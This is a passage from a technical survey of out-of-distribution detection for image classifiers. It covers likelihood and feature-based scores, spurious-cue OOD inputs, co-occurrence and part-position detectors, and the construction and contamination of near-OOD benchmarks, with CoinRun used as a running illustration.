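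Learned models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on one reason this happens in normalising flows, which are generative models that compute the likelihood p(x) exactly. Flows trained on raw images tend to capture correlations between pixels rather than what the image shows, so an image with simple local patterns can get a high likelihood whatever it depicts.

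Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Their model was trained on ImageNet, but it often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately too, so its restoration error was a very poor way to detect them. The error worked reasonably well for detecting images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

An accurate density would not solve the problem either, because the most probable point can be untypical. Suppose an image is represented by 10,000 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The point of highest density has every number at 0, like an evenly grey picture. Real draws are nearly always about √10,000 = 100 away from that point, yet the grey picture gets the lowest alarm score. A detector could instead flag inputs at an unusual distance from the centre, but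 Li and colleagues point out that this choice of statistic is arbitrary. The average of the 10,000 numbers is also close to 0 in real draws, so a detector that used the average would not flag the grey picture.

A density for ID inputs also contains no information about what else might turn up. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD rises with the ratio

p(x|OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the ID density. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The exact ID density makes inputs suspicious when they are far from 0 in either direction, and the AUROC works out at 0.86. The ratio rises only to the right, and ranking inputs by it gives 0.92. A badly wrong ID model, centred very far to the left, produces the same ranking as the ratio, so the worse model is the better detector.

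Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not merely a fix for failing densities. Using it requires p(x|OOD) or a stand-in, so someone has to decide in advance what kind of novelty to look for.

A detector's designer must also choose the right level of detail. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over 10. A model of breed frequencies then gives each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed. Li and colleagues note that this difference doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

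### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues mainly target detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on ID data. To find out how much of the error comes from the score and how much from the features, they took four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets: iNaturalist, pictures of textures, and ImageNet-OOD (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's collection of new classes). For each pair of network and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates ID from OOD feature vectors. The oracle learns from labelled examples of both, whereas an ordinary detector has no OOD examples.

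They also computed the Mahalanobis score on a favourable selection of feature directions. To find it, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. If A_all is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score, A_sel its AUROC on the selected directions and A_oracle that of the oracle, the shortfall from a perfect score splits into three parts:

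1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_sel − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_sel)

The first part is the error from indistinguishable features, where even the oracle cannot separate ID from OOD. The second is the error from irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance and obscure the useful directions. The third is the remaining error. Keeping only the relevant directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

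Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled about 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without encoding what separates cats from dogs. Similarly, an agent can do well on CoinRun's training levels without precise features for the coin's position.

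The irrelevant features are harder to remove because the useful directions differ between OOD datasets. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions selected for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Someone who has only ID data therefore cannot tell which directions to keep.

Training on some OOD examples has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers to train a third class for everything else. The network handled bottles and cans well, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

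The errors fall only slowly as networks get larger. In the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, indistinguishable features still caused more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call this part of the error irreducible. Their oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some features that a flat one cannot. The estimate also applies only to one feature vector from one network, and an earlier layer may contain more information. Neither point affects the finding that the useful directions differ between OOD datasets.

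### New scores and the two errors

Much of the later work proposes new scores instead of defending the old ones. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and reports the same kind of gap. Balachandran measured how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, a classifier with access to OOD labels could use these measurements to separate ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. In one of the hardest settings, where the new class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.882 for the classifier.

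*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) comes closest to a defence. It examines a score that measures how far a feature vector sticks out of the subspace where ID features lie. A long vector at a small angle to the subspace can stick out further than a short vector at a large angle. In the paper's illustration, an ID input scores 0.5 and an OOD input only 0.3. Dividing by the vector's length changes the scores to 0.05 and 0.71, so the OOD input correctly scores higher. On near-OOD test sets, which are hard to tell from the training data, this correction raised the AUROC by 0.160 to 0.178 for every network. The paper calls the earlier failure "a scoring artifact, not a capacity limit". The improvement is good evidence that those features contained usable information, and it fits Li and colleagues' second kind of error.

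CORE combines output and feature information. The logit of the predicted class depends only on the part of z that lies along that class's weight vector w in the last layer. Yang, Kim and Bahk separate this part from the residual:

z_∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

z_⊥ = z − z_∥

They found that the residuals of genuine members of a class tend to point in a characteristic direction. From training images, they compute the average direction μ_c for each class c. When the network assigns a new image to class c, they take the cosine of the angle between its residual and μ_c, then combine it with the negative energy. Written as an alarm score:

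S_CORE(x) = −[N(log Σ_k exp f_k(x)) + N(cos(z_⊥, μ_c))]

Here N puts each quantity on a common scale by subtracting its mean on in-distribution training data and dividing by its standard deviation. The researchers tested five combinations of network and training set, treating inputs from new classes as out-of-distribution. The average AUROC was 0.806 with the energy alone, 0.813 with the residual alone and 0.849 with both.

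The two signals can be correlated even though z_∥ and z_⊥ are at right angles, because right angles don't guarantee statistical independence. Yang, Kim and Bahk argue from the right angles that the signals fail nearly independently, but the correlation was 0.30 and 0.40 in two of their settings. A very high confidence can also outweigh an odd residual in the sum, although they describe the sum as raising an alarm when either signal is abnormal.

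The residual can make detection worse when the new classes are very similar to the old ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the energy alone reached an AUROC of 0.792 and CORE reached 0.774. CORE can reduce the error from irrelevant features by picking out a useful direction for each class. It cannot reduce the error from indistinguishable features because it uses the same feature vector as the other scores, so a cat and a dog that produce the same z get the same CORE score.

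Other methods are also designed to choose better directions. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores the directions that are decisive for the classifier separately from the insignificant ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance only within the directions where activity for the predicted class is concentrated. It chooses these directions from ID data alone, so it too can reduce only the error from irrelevant features.

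A score that concentrates on a class's typical features risks missing lookalikes, which may be hardest to detect in those features. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) found that OOD images partly activate the core features of the known class they most resemble. For example, some iNaturalist images that a network labelled "plant pot" strongly activated its plant-pot features.

Reducing the error from indistinguishable features requires information that z has lost. In many image networks, each feature is the average of a grid of values from different parts of the image. The grids (0, 0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same average but different maximums. *Catalyst* (2026) adjusts an existing score using statistics computed from these grids before averaging, so it could reduce this error. It would not necessarily help with a coin that has moved, because (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same average,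 maximum and spread.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses every layer of the network and subtracts, at each one, the typical values for the class that the image most resembles. This cut the average FPR95 from 46.14% with the raw values to 38.11%. The paper notes that the subtraction "does not create information", so the gain comes from removing irrelevant variation. However, the earlier layers may preserve differences that have disappeared by the last one.

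Some cases remain hard despite these improvements. On the image collection *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every combination of a supervised network and a post-hoc score accepted most OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that did not use OOD labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance-based detectors were the strongest family, but their average AUROC was only 0.553 even when the best one was picked for each setting.

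## Familiar parts in new combinations

An unfamiliar object has features a detector can measure as new, such as its shape or texture. When familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar arrangement, only the relation between them is new, and a score that adds up how unusual each object is will miss it, as in the mirrored CoinRun. Flagging every new combination would cause false alarms, because any training set will lack many harmless combinations. A hundred kinds of object make 4,950 pairs, even before counting where each object is.

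Much of the evidence comes from classifiers that learned a misleading cue, a feature that was correlated with the label in training but doesn't determine it.

### Landscapes without birds

Photographs of waterbirds often show water, so a classifier can get many of them right from the background alone. Ming and colleagues studied how this affects OOD detection. They distinguish invariant features, such as the shape of a bird's beak, from environmental features, such as the background, which only correlate with the label. A "spurious OOD" input, such as a boat on a lake, has familiar environmental features but belongs to none of the training classes. In an ordinary OOD input, such as a cat indoors, both kinds of feature are unfamiliar.

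The main experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds cut out and placed on photographs of water or land. The correlation r, the share of each type of bird placed on its matching background, was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.5, the background carries no information about the label. The spurious OOD images were landscapes from Places, which also supplied the backgrounds, so each was roughly a training image without the bird.

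The detector used the energy score of a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The table gives the FPR95, here the share of OOD images that pass as ID:

| Correlation r | Landscapes (spurious OOD) | iSUN (scenes) | LSUN (scenes) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.69% | 22.60% | 15.32% |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 43.22% | 43.30% | 25.53% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 57.40% | 52.68% | 43.89% |

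Nearly all of the rise for landscapes came between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rise is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 12 to 13 points between training runs. The trend is clearer in a second experiment, where the network learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on coloured backgrounds. The spurious OOD images were other digits on the same colours. The share that passed rose from 5.4% when colour was unrelated to the digit to 30.5% when the two were strongly related.

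Correlation can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the landscapes passed even when the background was uninformative. But the network clearly used the background. It classified 93.9% of the OOD images with water as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land as landbirds. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was about 95% to 97%, so those images didn't reveal the problem.

Ming and colleagues trained a network to recognise grey hair on photographs from CelebA, where most of the grey-haired people were men. When they showed it photographs of bald men, it classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired, and 71% passed as in-distribution.

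Changing the score helped far more with ordinary OOD images than with spurious ones. At r = 0.7, switching from the maximum softmax probability to the Mahalanobis distance cut the share of ordinary OOD images let through from 47.53% to 0.80%, but the share of landscapes only fell from 74.68% to 69.35%. A detector can therefore do almost perfectly on the usual test sets and still miss more than two thirds of the landscapes. Five training methods meant to discourage reliance on the environment barely helped, letting through 71% to 74% of the landscapes.

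### Confidence from the background alone

Ming and colleagues also prove that a simplified classifier can be arbitrarily confident about an input that contains no evidence for any of its classes. Their model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and η is the probability of class 1. The invariant features are normally distributed with mean y·μ_inv, which is the same in every environment. The environmental features z_e are also normally distributed, but their mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² differ between training environments.

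Training in several environments might seem to rule out reliance on the background, because its relation to the label keeps changing. The first step of the proof shows that it doesn't. Suppose there are no more environments than environmental features, and the means μ_e are linearly independent. Then there is a direction p, of length 1, and a positive number β such that

p·μ_e / σ_e² = β in every environment

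Finding p means solving one linear equation per environment, with at least as many unknowns as equations. For example, suppose two background features have equal variances, and their means for class 1 are 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another. Each feature's mean changes, but the mean of their sum is 4 in both. The sum is a shortcut that works in both training environments, and a classifier that uses it along with the invariant features can get a lower training loss than one that uses the invariant features alone.

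The second step takes an OOD input whose own features are at right angles to μ_inv, so they favour neither class. Only the background is left to determine the prediction:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β p·z_e − log(η/(1−η))))

For any confidence c between 0 and 1, a background with the following value produces exactly that confidence:

p·z_e = (1/2β) · log(c(1−η) / (η(1−c)))

If the classes are equally common and β = 1, 99% confidence requires a background value of about 2.30. With a variance of 1, this is only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean for class 1, so about a tenth of that class's training images would have a background at least as strong.

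The theorem proves that such inputs exist but doesn't show how common they are, and it applies only to the predicted probability. The OOD input lies midway between the two classes in its invariant features, so a distance-based score could still flag it if the classes are far apart and the network has kept those features.

### Large pretrained networks

Later results support that possibility. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ten pretrained networks on five datasets with misleading cues. They left the networks unchanged and used the biased training images only to set up the detectors. One network was DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of images without labels. Its AUROCs on four of the datasets were:

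| Spurious OOD images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 0.801 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Bald men, for a hair-colour task | 0.340 | 0.550 | 0.434 |
| Streets or countryside without the car | 0.643 | 0.941 | 0.839 |
| Cues without the ImageNet object | 0.849 | 0.837 | 0.805 |

The third row comes from UrbanCars, which has two cues, the background and an object beside the car. The OOD images keep both cues and leave out the car. The last row uses real photographs of things like bird feeders, which classifiers mistake for hummingbirds.

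Distance-based scores on these features detect the landscapes almost perfectly, but not the bald men. An AUROC of 0.340 means that bald men were usually scored as more familiar than the ID images. Perhaps the lack of hair barely changes the features of an otherwise ordinary portrait of a man. CelebA's noisy labels also make this test less reliable.

The improvement also depends on using the network without further training. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained two of the networks further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for feature-based scores. This training may have removed differences that the bird task didn't need, which would add to the error from indistinguishable features.

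CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, needs no training on Waterbirds. A CLIP-based detector that compares each image with the class names reached an AUROC of 0.984 in one result quoted by Zohrabi and colleagues, though other papers reported 0.90 and 0.93 for the same method. Zohrabi and colleagues caution that this isn't a full test of the problem, since the detector doesn't use the biased training data.

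Large models still use misleading cues, however. In an example from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water and not from the bird. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to such cues than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better. In *SpurLens* (2025), misleading cues on Waterbirds still significantly affected every multimodal language model tested.

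### When the object and the cue are both present

In the tests of spurious OOD detection, the cue appears without the true object. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin and the end wall are both in the level, but in different places. The closest match to this in Waterbirds is a waterbird on land. The training set contains some of these, so the benchmark counts them as in-distribution, and flagging one would be a false alarm.

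Zohrabi and colleagues propose a method that makes such birds look more familiar. It first represents each class by the average of its training features and assigns every training image to the class with the nearest average. Images that end up in the wrong class often have the other class's background, so they get an average of their own. The method sorts and averages once more, then uses an image's distance to the nearest average as its alarm score. Averaged over the five datasets and ten networks, its AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.807 for nearest neighbours. But if a few of CoinRun's training levels had a displaced coin, the same procedure could teach the detector to treat displaced coins as normal, even if the agent had not learned to collect them.

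Conflicting evidence can also make a classifier less confident, which an output score would detect. Suppose a waterbird's shape adds 3 to the log-odds of "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3. If the classes are equally common, the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 50%, and a detector based on that probability flags the image. If the background subtracts 8 instead, the probability falls to 0.7%, and the classifier is confidently wrong. The detector therefore misses images where the background strongly outweighs the shape, which are also the ones the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

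### Which objects appear together

A detector could instead record combinations. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) do this with a method called OCO in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*. An image network turns the picture into a grid of features, and a module called slot attention divides the grid among six slots. The slots compete for regions, so that each ideally captures one object or part. A classifier then assigns each slot one of the training classes.

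For every training image, OCO counts how many slots each class received, for example four for "dog" and two for "cat". It stores each list of counts that contains at least two classes. A test image then gets one of three scores, where higher means more familiar:

- If all six slots have the same class, the score is the highest class probability for the whole image times the highest probability in any slot.
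- If the slots have several classes and their counts match a stored list, OCO compares the dominant class with each of the others. With a and b as the two classes' highest slot probabilities, the score is the average of a + b − ab.
- If the counts match no stored list, the score is the highest probability in any slot.

A new combination therefore doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.5, the image scores 0.975 when its combination occurred in training and 0.95 when it didn't. A confident slot can make an image look familiar no matter how strange the combination is.

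On ImageNet, with DINOv2 as the image network, OCO reached a mean AUROC of 0.878 over five OOD datasets, compared with 0.870 for the next-best method. In a smaller test with 200 classes, the co-occurrence scores raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.937 when the slots had also learned to reconstruct the image features, but lowered it from 0.908 to 0.894 when they had not. All the OOD datasets consist of classes or textures absent from training, so these results don't show how well OCO detects familiar objects in new combinations.

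The method also requires 20 epochs of extra training, and its performance drops sharply with more than six slots. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it does only moderately well on small objects.

OCO is better suited to noticing an unusual set of objects than an unusual arrangement of them. For CoinRun, it would first need classes for things like coins and walls. Even then, moving the coin would leave the counts for the whole level unchanged, because the lists contain no positions. The slot probabilities might shift a little, but the score doesn't measure the distance between the coin and the wall. If OCO instead saw only part of the level at a time, and every training view with a coin also included the end wall, a coin without the wall would be a new set of objects, which OCO could assign to the third group.

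### Where the parts are

Component-based detection, or CoOD, does compare positions. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) first have a language model list the visible parts of each class, such as the rim, body, handle and base of a cup. They then use CLIP to help locate the object and its parts in the image. CoOD zooms in on the object and blurs everything outside the part it is examining.

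The first of its two scores measures whether the right parts are there. For each class y, it multiplies the probability of the class by the average probability of its parts, and it keeps the highest result:

CSS(x) = max_y P(y|x) · average over parts p of P(p|x_p)

Here x_p is the image with everything except part p blurred. The second score, CCS, measures whether the parts are in the right places. CoOD picks up to four small patches from each part and pairs them with similar patches in a reference set containing 1% of the training images. It then looks for the shift, rotation, stretch or shear that best aligns the paired positions, and chooses the reference image with the smallest remaining error. If d is the distance left between two paired patches and s is the similarity of their features, then

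CCS(x) = average over pairs of exp(−d²) · s

again taking the highest value over the classes. The final score is CSS + α·CCS, with a weight α of 0.2 to 0.5, and a low total means a stronger case for an alarm. Moving or tilting the whole cup makes little difference, because the alignment cancels it out. Moving the handle inside the cup leaves an error.

Liu and colleagues tested detectors on generated pictures of objects with one part in an impossible position. The in-distribution pictures came from the same generator and random seeds, with the part in its normal place. CoOD reached an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.763 for the best earlier method. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the normal pictures, CoOD also accepted 46.4% of the impossible ones.

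Some of that success may come from the part names alone, without comparing positions. A faster version of CoOD, which uses the part names but does no alignment, reached 0.811 on the same pictures. The full method did less well on real photographs of classes with similar parts, such as unicycles and tricycles, with an AUROC of 0.754. It processes about 1.5 images per second on a fast graphics card, compared with 85 for the faster version and 89 for a simple CLIP detector.

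CoOD would probably miss the moved coin if used as designed. The parts it considers belong to a single object, and it zooms in on that object before comparing anything. A coin looks the same close up wherever it is in the level, so zooming in removes the information that matters, which is the coin's location.

An adapted version could treat the whole level as one object, with the coin, the wall and the platforms as its parts. But CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, so even a harmless level's platforms might not line up with those in any reference level. The coin would also have little weight in the average. If it made up one in ten of the paired patches, moving it could remove at most a tenth of the sum, as long as the other pairs stayed aligned. Ordinary differences between layouts could easily change the score by more than that.

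## Near-OOD benchmarks and what "near" measures

A level with a moved coin looks almost exactly like a training level, so the change is easy to miss. Image classification researchers have built test sets for this kind of difficulty. They call an OOD test set near-OOD if it is hard to tell from the training data, and far-OOD if it is easy. Benchmarks differ in how they measure "near".

### Building a near-OOD test

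A common small test uses CIFAR-100 as OOD data for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Both datasets contain small photographs of objects, drawn from the same larger collection, so they differ in their classes but hardly in style. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 in the near-OOD group with Tiny ImageNet, after removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. Their far-OOD group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

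For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. The categories were chosen using distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning.

NINCO is much smaller, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. It comes from *In or Out?* by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), who inspected every image themselves. They removed an image if an object from any of the 1,000 training classes was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell whether one was. They displayed a network's top five predictions beside each image as a memory aid.

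### Sorting by meaning or by difficulty

Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR test sets into near- and far-OOD by what the images show. They considered this too ambiguous for ImageNet because its classes are so diverse, so they sorted its test sets by how well detectors did on them. They called the harder sets near-OOD and put the easier ones, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, in the far-OOD group.

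On ImageNet, near-OOD detection is therefore harder by construction. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) describes OpenOOD's near and far groups as indicating semantic distance from the training data, but this is true only of the CIFAR groups.

Inputs that are closer in meaning to the training data can also be easier to detect. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD group is CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD group contains digits, textures and scenes. The near-OOD group was slightly easier to detect with both the softmax probability (AUROC 0.803, compared with 0.778 for far-OOD) and the energy score (0.809, compared with 0.798).

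Difficulty also depends on the network. For one network in *Don't Replace, Complement*, the energy score's AUROC averaged 0.648 on SSB-hard and NINCO but 0.526 on the three far-OOD sets. Sorting the test sets by these averages would swap the near and far labels. Guglielmo and Masana found an even larger effect for a version of ASH, a method that sets the weaker feature values to zero before computing the energy. Its AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, was 0.897 with ResNet-50 and 0.269 with the newer ConvNeXt-B. They traced the failure to negative feature values, which ResNet-50 doesn't produce at the layer where ASH is applied.

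An image can look nothing like the training data and still be hard to detect as OOD. An entirely black image, for example, looks like no photograph in ImageNet, so it should be about as far-OOD as an image can be. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis score classified all of them as ID, although the same combination did well on NINCO's photographs.

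### Scores in 2023

The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5, where the OOD data are test images from new classes. The networks are a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with no extra training data.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
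| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of these five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best everywhere. On ImageNet, replacing the softmax baseline with ASH raised the far-OOD result by 0.105 but the near-OOD one by only 0.022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

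The highest near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.822, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that shows the network altered copies of its training images. Zhang and colleagues also tried two large pretrained models. CLIP clearly improved far-OOD detection but gave mixed results on near-OOD data, whereas DINOv2 beat an ordinary classifier of the same size on both.

### Training objects in the test set

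These numbers depend on the OOD images actually being OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background. They found that test sets break this rule in two ways. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a training class, as "hayfield" does with ImageNet's "hay". Other times the category doesn't overlap, but an image contains a training object, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife.

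Researchers looked through 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images.

A better network can score worse on a benchmark if some of its OOD images contain ID objects. One image labelled OOD shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, but "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole confidently enough to classify the image as ID, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 didn't recognise the pole, so its low confidence counted as a correct detection.

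Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images from each sample of 400 and scored the rest again. They used FPR95 with ID as the positive class, so lower values mean fewer missed OOD images. On Species, a set of wildlife photographs whose sample was 57% contaminated, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax probability and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. Contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and understated the gap between them. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained ImageNet objects.

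It also limits how well an ideal detector can do. Suppose a detector gives every genuine OOD image in SSB-hard a higher alarm score than any ID image, and scores the contaminated 41.6% just like ordinary ImageNet photographs. A contaminated image then outranks a random ID image half the time, so

AUROC = 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × ½ = 0.792

At the usual threshold, this detector would accept 95% of the contaminated images, which gives an FPR95 of about 40%.

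### Scores in 2026

The best recent results are well past that limit. The table shows the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR95 on each test set, again with ID as the positive class. The first two rows come from Dai and colleagues, who compared ten scores, and the last row comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, which compares 21 scores. All three networks had their final training on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Earlier training | SSB-hard AUROC | SSB-hard FPR95 | NINCO AUROC | NINCO FPR95 |
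|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.732 | 76.8% | 0.818 | 60.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Large unlabelled image collection | 0.762 | 78.4% | 0.815 | 54.4% |
| EVA02-L | Self-supervised training, then ImageNet-21K labels | 0.927 | 33.1% | 0.967 | 16.9% |

The best-performing OOD score for EVA02-L on SSB-hard was ViM, which combines the logits with how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training features. On NINCO, it was a Mahalanobis distance computed on features scaled to length 1. Choosing the best-performing score separately for each test set slightly inflates the results for all three networks, but it can't explain the difference between them. The network and its training mattered much more than the choice among recent scores.

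EVA02-L's score of 0.927 on SSB-hard is hard to interpret. If the 41.6% figure holds for the whole set, even a network that perfectly detected every clean image would have to give a contaminated image a higher alarm score than a random ID image at least 82% of the time to match it. EVA02-L may reach this score because many of the ImageNet objects are small or in the background. It may also have learned the labels of the supposedly new classes during training, and even trained on some of the test images, since SSB-hard consists of ImageNet-21K images.

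NINCO is a better guide because it is clean and takes only one of its 64 classes from ImageNet-21K. Some of the other classes also occur there, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet-21K didn't improve noticeably more on those classes than on the rest. EVA02-L's NINCO result is therefore good evidence of progress. The network also did better on NINCO, a near-OOD set, than on Textures, a far-OOD set where its best AUROC was 0.941, although contamination in Textures may explain the difference.

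*Fi-ImageNet-1k* is a harder test, with 655 images that were in ImageNet's validation set by mistake. One was labelled "electric ray" but shows a Denison barb. Because the images passed ImageNet's own selection, a detector can't use differences between collections to recognise them. EVA02-L's best AUROC on them was 0.842, and its best FPR95 was 65.0%.

Such differences can produce high scores that don't carry over to new datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained a linear classifier on network features to separate ID from OOD images. Averaged over 11 ImageNet networks, its AUROC was 0.989 when trained on other images from the OOD dataset it was tested on. It was 0.917 when trained only on the other OOD datasets, compared with 0.891 for a score that used no OOD data. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 0.945, 0.747 and 0.808, so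 training on other OOD datasets was worse than using none. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set, as many papers do, caused no such inflation.

### Degrees of shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that asking whether an image is OOD leads to a sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains you can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. For example, an "African bush elephant" has a different label from ImageNet's "African elephant", but the pictures are nearly the same. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, instead grades images by their amount of shift.

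The grading uses CLIP, which represents images and texts in the same feature space. Long and colleagues trained a rotation of this space that collects content in the first half of the numbers and style in the second. For training they used short texts, which are easy to vary. Given "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a car", for instance, the two dog texts should be close together in the first half and the two photo texts in the second. They then applied the same rotation to images. If s(x) is the first half for image x, and x_i ranges over the ImageNet-1K images, the semantic shift is the distance to the nearest one:

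D_sem(x) = min_i dist(s(x), s(x_i))

The second half gives the covariate shift in the same way. Long and colleagues divided ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each kind of shift, making 64 groups, and tested detectors that used a ResNet-50.

For most scores, the AUROC rose by nearly 0.4 from the lowest semantic level to the highest. With the softmax probability as the score, it rose by about 0.056 per semantic level and fell by about 0.020 per level of covariate shift. It rose by only 0.013 per semantic level for GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, and by 0.008 for RankFeat. Long and colleagues suspect that these two methods rely on low-level image properties that CLIP doesn't capture.

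The result supports the intuition that more similar classes are harder to detect, without drawing a sharp line between ID and OOD. But IS-OOD measures shift using CLIP, so if CLIP barely encodes a difference, such as the exact position of a small object, IS-OOD will record almost no shift.

### Splitting ImageNet itself

By 2025, CLIP-based detectors were reaching AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 on the usual far-OOD sets, which left little room to compare them. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduced ImageNet-X as a harder test. SSB-hard and NINCO were already hard, but Noda and colleagues worried that OOD images from another dataset also differ in style. They therefore split ImageNet-1K's own classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, dividing closely related ones between the two halves. For example, "Dalmatian" is ID and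 "Great Pyrenees", another dog breed, is OOD.

CLIP's training data may well include both breeds. "OOD" here describes any class outside the list that the user wants to recognise, even if the model has learned about it.

The table gives AUROCs for four of the nine methods they tested. MCM uses only the names of the ID classes. NegLabel and CLIPN add labels or prompts for things outside those classes, and NegPrompt learns such prompts from 16 images per class. The last column comes from a related test on wildlife-camera photographs, with some animal species as ID and others as OOD.

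| Method | Far-OOD sets | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.764 |
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.787 |
| CLIPN | 0.938 | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.616 |
| NegPrompt | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.576 |

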